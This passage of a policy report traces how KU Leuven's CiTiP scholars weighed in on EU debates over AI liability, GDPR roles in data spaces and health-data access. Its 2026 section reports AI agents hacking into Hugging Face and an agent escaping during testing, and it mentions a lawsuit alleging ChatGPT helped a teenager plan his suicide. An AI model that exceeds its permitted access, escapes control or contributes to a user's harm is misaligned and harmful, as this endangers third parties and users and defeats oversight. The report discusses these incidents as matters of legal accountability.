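| Link to the worse illness | Medical evidence | Medical evidence | Medical evidence, unless a court presumes that the defect caused the damage |

### What the centre's scholars think

In *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (2023), De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing examined both directives when they were still proposals. They welcomed both but wanted lawmakers to clarify terms, the position of claimants, the many open questions about fault, and how the directives related to other EU and international initiatives.

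Their more fundamental objection was that the Commission wanted the Product Liability Directive to cover all liability issues with AI, and so detached it from the idea of a product. A traditional product leaves the factory in a fixed state, so a court can ask whether it was safe at that moment, while a program that changes every month is more like a continuing service. This criticism of the concept is fair, but excluding software would have left the patient without the only claim that does not depend on fault. The final directive also partly addresses the problem by tying responsibility to the manufacturer's continuing control.

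The later Cambridge handbook chapter *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence* concentrates on national law, using Belgium as its example. Even with an AI Liability Directive, national courts would have decided what counted as fault and as a causal link. The proposed directive treated fault as the breach of a duty of care, whereas Belgian scholars commonly see care as a standard for judging conduct rather than a separate duty. Belgian law at the time also required that the person at fault had acted freely and could understand the consequences, and the proposal left open whether this requirement would still apply. Book 6 seems to have dropped it, although some scholars believe it still applies through the excuses available to defendants.

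The chapter argues that judges need enough digital knowledge to assess how people and machines interact in an accident. It also recommends more interdisciplinary work, including policy prototyping, in which people try out draft rules before lawmakers adopt them. In *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, Li and Schütte share the concern about national differences and argue that these differences might keep the proposal from reaching its full potential.

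One can also argue that Europe does not need special rules for AI. In 2025, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary. An expert group set up by the Commission found in 2019 that national laws give victims at least basic protection, although it recommended changes. Belgium's rule on partial compensation supports this argument, because it eases one of the main problems of proof without mentioning AI.

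Other critics think the EU did too little. Hacker's *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022) calls the Commission's approach half-hearted. De Boiscuille's *New product liability in the Age of AI* credits the reform with bringing AI within product liability but finds it only partly adapted to the problems of evidence. According to the law firm DDG, a study for the European Parliament found the revised directive fundamentally unsuited to AI.

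The case for relying on existing law is fairly strong for the patient with the missed tumour, who can sue the manufacturer without proving fault and the hospital under Book 6. It is weaker for someone who loses a job opportunity because recruitment software discriminates. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination as such. The applicant must rely on national law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have provided.

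### Who is responsible for data in a shared data space

Data protection law also deals with many parties, but it assigns them roles before anything goes wrong. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The French data protection authority, CNIL, counts the type of data, the storage period and the categories of recipients among the essential decisions about "how". Parties that make such decisions together are joint controllers.

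These roles are hard to assign in a data space, where many organisations exchange data under common rules. *Towards a holistic EU data governance*, a study by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, found in interviews that people who work on data sharing struggle to know who does what and who decides what. Marta Musidlowska and Matteo Frigeri address this problem in their two posts, the first about controllers and the second about processors. They examine how the accountability principle, the duty to comply with the GDPR and be able to prove it, applies at different layers of a data space. CiTiP's announcements describe the roles as increasingly complex to define but do not include the posts' scenarios or conclusions.

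For example, three hospitals might share lung scans through a data space run by an association, with a cloud company storing the scans and a software firm using them to train a diagnostic program.

- Each hospital is a controller, because it decides to share its patients' scans.
- The software firm is a controller for the training, which serves its own purpose.
- The cloud company is a processor as long as it follows instructions. If it used the scans to develop a product of its own, it would become a controller for that use, a consequence that *Data Commodification and the Law* (2025) also describes.
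- The association is the difficult case. It may never open a single scan, but its rulebook may determine who can use them, for what and for how long.

A case about online advertising suggests that the association could be a joint controller. IAB Europe, an industry body, designed a framework for recording internet users' privacy preferences and passing them on to advertisers. Belleflamme (2025) explains that, although IAB Europe did not process the data directly, the EU Court of Justice treated it as a joint controller with its members in March 2024 because it influenced the purposes and means of the processing. A Belgian appeal court ruled in the same case on 14 May 2025, one day after Musidlowska and Frigeri's first post.

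The association could reply that every shared system needs rules and that writing them is not deciding how others use data. That is convincing if the rulebook only sets file formats and security standards, but much less so if the association selects the permitted research purposes. Duhs (2026), in *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?*, sees a trend among regulators and courts towards treating parties as controllers to protect individuals, so the association would be wise to prepare to be treated as one.

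The answer affects who pays. If the scans leak because of a GDPR breach, Article 82 makes every controller involved in the unlawful processing liable for the damage, unless it proves it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke its own GDPR duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The controllers can divide the compensation among themselves afterwards, but the patients don't have to work out each party's share first. That puts them in a better position than the patient with the missed tumour, who has to find out where the error arose.

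### Controlled access and the choice to stay offline

Secure processing environments are controlled settings for sensitive data. Andrea Palumbo and Leander Stähler describe them as an emerging legal concept that appears in more and more EU laws on data access, and examine the new legal questions they raise. Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, public bodies may grant access to health data for research and other secondary uses only through such environments. According to TEHDAS2, a project that writes technical specifications for the system, an outside organisation may run the environment for them. In that case, one organisation approves the research, another runs the computers and a third analyses the data, so responsibility for a leak again depends on which organisation made which decisions.

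In a later post, Musidlowska argues that the same regulation promotes digital healthcare but offers only limited safeguards to patients who are unable or unwilling to go online. Musidlowska also raises the possibility of a "right not to use the Internet". *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet* argues more broadly for such a right, as a protection of personal freedom.

The right could let patients book appointments by telephone or get test results on paper. Hospitals would have to pay for these services alongside their digital ones, and someone would have to decide whether a patient who dislikes apps has the same claim as one who cannot use them. The right would do little for privacy by itself, since a hospital can store and share a patient's electronic record even if the patient never goes online.

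## Use of the blog and its authors' work in EU policy debates

In 2023, two briefings for members of the European Parliament cited a paper on AI liability by Orian Dheu, Jan De Bruyne and Charlotte Ducuing. This is the clearest evidence of CiTiP's work being used in an EU debate. A simple web search found no official EU text that cites a post on the CiTiP Blog, although search engines often miss the footnotes of long official studies.

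An official text that cites a post would show that someone in the institutions had read the blog. A citation of an article shows that someone there had read an author's other work. An advisory role gives a scholar access to officials, but not necessarily influence over them. A law may also match a scholar's conclusions for reasons unrelated to the scholar's work.

| Kind of evidence, strongest first | What the record shows |
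|---|---|
| An official text cites a blog post | No known example |
| An official text cites an article by the centre's scholars | Two parliamentary briefings from 2023 |
| A formal advisory role or a consultation response | Unclear |
| The same conclusion, with no documented link | Several points on liability |

### The two briefings

The European Commission published its two liability proposals on 28 September 2022. Dheu, De Bruyne and Ducuing's first analysis is dated 6 October. De Bruyne and colleagues published a journal article with a nearly identical title in 2023.

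*Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for MEPs by the Parliament's research service, lists the 2022 paper first among the academic views. It reports that the three scholars liked the proposal's narrow focus, its fit with the AI Act and the option of adding no-fault liability later. They warned that national judges would decide case by case whether a fault was "reasonably likely" to have influenced an AI system's output, so similar claims could end differently in different countries. They also wanted the text to address the technical expertise and money that victims need to prove a claim.

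In its briefing on the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) cited the same paper on software, types of damage, proof, insurance and the definition of businesses that can be liable. The scholars' main criticism was that the term "economic operator" was confusing and too broad, because it extended liability from manufacturers to importers, EU representatives and online platforms.

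The citation is weak evidence that the Leuven scholars influenced the directive. In April 2023, the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on it proposed to remove data loss from the types of damage covered and to drop presumptions that help claimants in cases involving highly complex products. Dheu and colleagues had supported both provisions, and the final directive covers data loss and eases proof in complex cases. But the Commission had originally proposed both, and the consumer organisation BEUC and the legal scholar Wagner had also welcomed the cover for data. The Leuven scholars disagreed with the Commission on "economic operator" but did not prevail, and importers and EU representatives can still be liable.

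Neither briefing names CiTiP, and both carry a disclaimer that their content is not an official Parliament position. The briefings show that parliamentary staff read the paper and thought MEPs should know about it.

### The Parliament's liability studies

The Parliament's legal affairs committee later asked for two longer studies, both by scholars outside the centre. It is unclear whether either cites CiTiP's work, but their conclusions can be compared with it.

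Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had considered too few options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability (liability without fault). Hacker recommended covering general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and eventually replacing the AI directive with a regulation on software liability. Hacker had already called the Commission's approach half-hearted in 2022, so these recommendations probably draw more on Hacker's earlier work than on anyone in Leuven.

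Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, compared four options:

- **Withdraw the AI Liability Directive.** Member states would then develop separate rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering an AI bill.
- **Adopt it unchanged.** Bertolini considered this even worse, because courts would prefer familiar national rules while the directive stood in the way of a better law.
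- **Add a fault-based rule for high-risk systems.** The defendant would have to prove that it had met its duties.
- **Make liability for high-risk systems strict.** This was Bertolini's preferred option. Careful conduct would be no defence, and the only general exception would be for events such as natural disasters.

Under strict liability, the patient with the missed tumour could claim compensation from the program's provider or the hospital without proving that either had made a mistake. Whoever paid could then try to recover the money from the company responsible for the error. Bertolini expects businesses to insure themselves and include the premium in their prices.

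Bertolini and the Leuven scholars both feared that national courts would interpret the directive in different ways. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission's impact assessment had warned of legal fragmentation, and Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had complained about an imprecise term. They also differed on the remedy. Dheu and colleagues wanted clearer terms in a fault-based directive and liked the option of adding strict liability later, whereas Bertolini wanted strict liability for high-risk systems from the start.

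A third study shows why personal connections are also poor evidence. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) examined overlaps between EU digital laws for the Parliament's industry committee. Three of its five authors work at Timelex, the law firm of Jos Dumortier, who founded one of CiTiP's predecessors. Eyup Kun's post describes logging as a welcome source of security data, but the study lists it among the duties that the AI Act and data protection law duplicate.

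### Guidance on AI medical devices

Elisabetta Biasin and Marie Kohoutova's post is a good test case for policy influence because it makes recommendations for the next guidance from a specific body, the Medical Device Coordination Group. It is still unclear whether later guidance adopted any of them, and checking would require the full post, not just CiTiP's short announcement.

The AI omnibus changed the rules on overlapping duties, so the group has reason to revise its answers whether or not anyone there read the post. More guidance on overlaps would therefore be very weak evidence that the post influenced the group. An unusual solution that appeared first in the post and then in the guidance would be much stronger evidence, and a citation would be stronger still.

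### The liability debate from 2020 to 2026

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission's 2022 proposal instead kept the requirement of fault. According to the Parliament's timeline, work on the proposal stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024.

MEPs still disagreed about the AI liability directive in early 2025. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively exchange in the internal market committee on 28 January 2025. The legal affairs committee held a hearing two days later. The Parliament's timeline does not name the speakers, so it does not show whether anyone from Leuven took part.

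In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Many MEPs criticised the decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. The internal market committee, by contrast, called in May for the proposal to be rejected. Bertolini finished the study in July, before the withdrawal became official on 6 October.

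The subject returned in 2026 after incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. The Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents. According to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in mid-October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

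The Parliament debated the matter in plenary on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right MEP who had led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the disagreement doesn't entirely follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in Jahangir's podcast that some MEPs see gaps in the law. Among them he named Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive.

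Kokalari's answer works better for prevention than for compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. The Product Liability Directive doesn't fill the whole gap either:

- It compensates natural persons, so a company that an AI agent has hacked cannot use it.
- A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market. That defence could cover an agent that escapes during internal testing.

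The withdrawn directive would have helped companies and individuals with fault-based claims, so the Socialists and Greens are right that a gap exists. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is especially strong. Reviving the 2022 text is a weaker answer, at least if Bertolini is right that adopting it unchanged would be worse than having no directive.

CiTiP's authors have no documented role in the 2026 debate. Outside scholars do not speak in plenary, so their ideas reach it only through politicians and officials who read their work or talk to them. Jahangir's two guests were Uuk and the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei. The centre's known contribution dates from the debate's early years, when parliamentary staff were explaining the proposals to MEPs.

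### Advice, teaching and the press

CiTiP's researchers also work through the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, which informs Flemish and Belgian organisations about the legal, ethical and social effects of AI. In May 2025, CiTiP was recruiting junior researchers to study AI's legal and ethical challenges there. The organisations the centre informs mostly apply EU law rather than write it, but they can pass on what they learn. For instance, a Belgian authority might report a problem with a rule to the government, which negotiates EU laws in the Council.

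CiTiP also promotes IusStart, through which students, academics and law firms give Belgian start-ups free legal advice. Teaching is an older channel of influence, but its effect is hard to trace because a lawyer who learned a particular reading of the AI Act in a course could use it for years without citing the teacher.

In October 2025, the Flemish newspaper *De Morgen* interviewed De Bruyne and Rob Heyman about Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. The interview appeared less than three weeks after the AI Liability Directive was formally withdrawn. The case raises the question of who is responsible when an AI system contributes to harm, which the directive was meant to make easier to answer in court.

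Other appearances dealt with EU legislation more directly. In September 2025, CiTiP shared a researcher's post about going on the Flemish talk show *De Afspraak* to explain the EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. The same month, Peggy Valcke gave a keynote at a Brussels workshop on media freedom and was optimistic about the effect of the EU's new media freedom law. Such appearances can make a scholar known to officials, but they do not show that officials changed any legislative text as a result.

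### What a blog can offer policymakers

The 2022 liability paper is the best evidence that speed matters. The three scholars finished a first analysis within days, so Madiega could cite it in February 2023 without waiting for the journal article. It was also easy to find. The footnote in the product liability briefing links through a Google search result to a free copy in KU Leuven's repository, which suggests that someone in the research service found it through Google.

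Posts on the CiTiP Blog do not always appear promptly, although a blog post can be quick to publish and easy to find. Biasin and Kohoutova's post came out about four months after the medical-device guidance, and Arno Cuypers's came out about four months after the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI. By then, the posts could influence only a later revision of each document.

Blog posts suit narrow legal points. For example, an official drafting guidance on crime prediction could use a thousand-word post on the meaning of "solely". The liability paper's warning about national courts needed more space because it depended on how different legal systems understand fault. A post could raise that problem, but an official would want the longer analysis before changing a directive.

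The parliamentary briefings avoid giving one author too much weight by presenting scholars alongside consumer groups and trade associations that disagree with them. A researcher's interests may depend on which project funds the work, so they can be harder to identify than a trade association's, which are usually obvious from its name. CiTiP receives EU research money while its authors assess the Commission's proposals, though they have often criticised the Commission.
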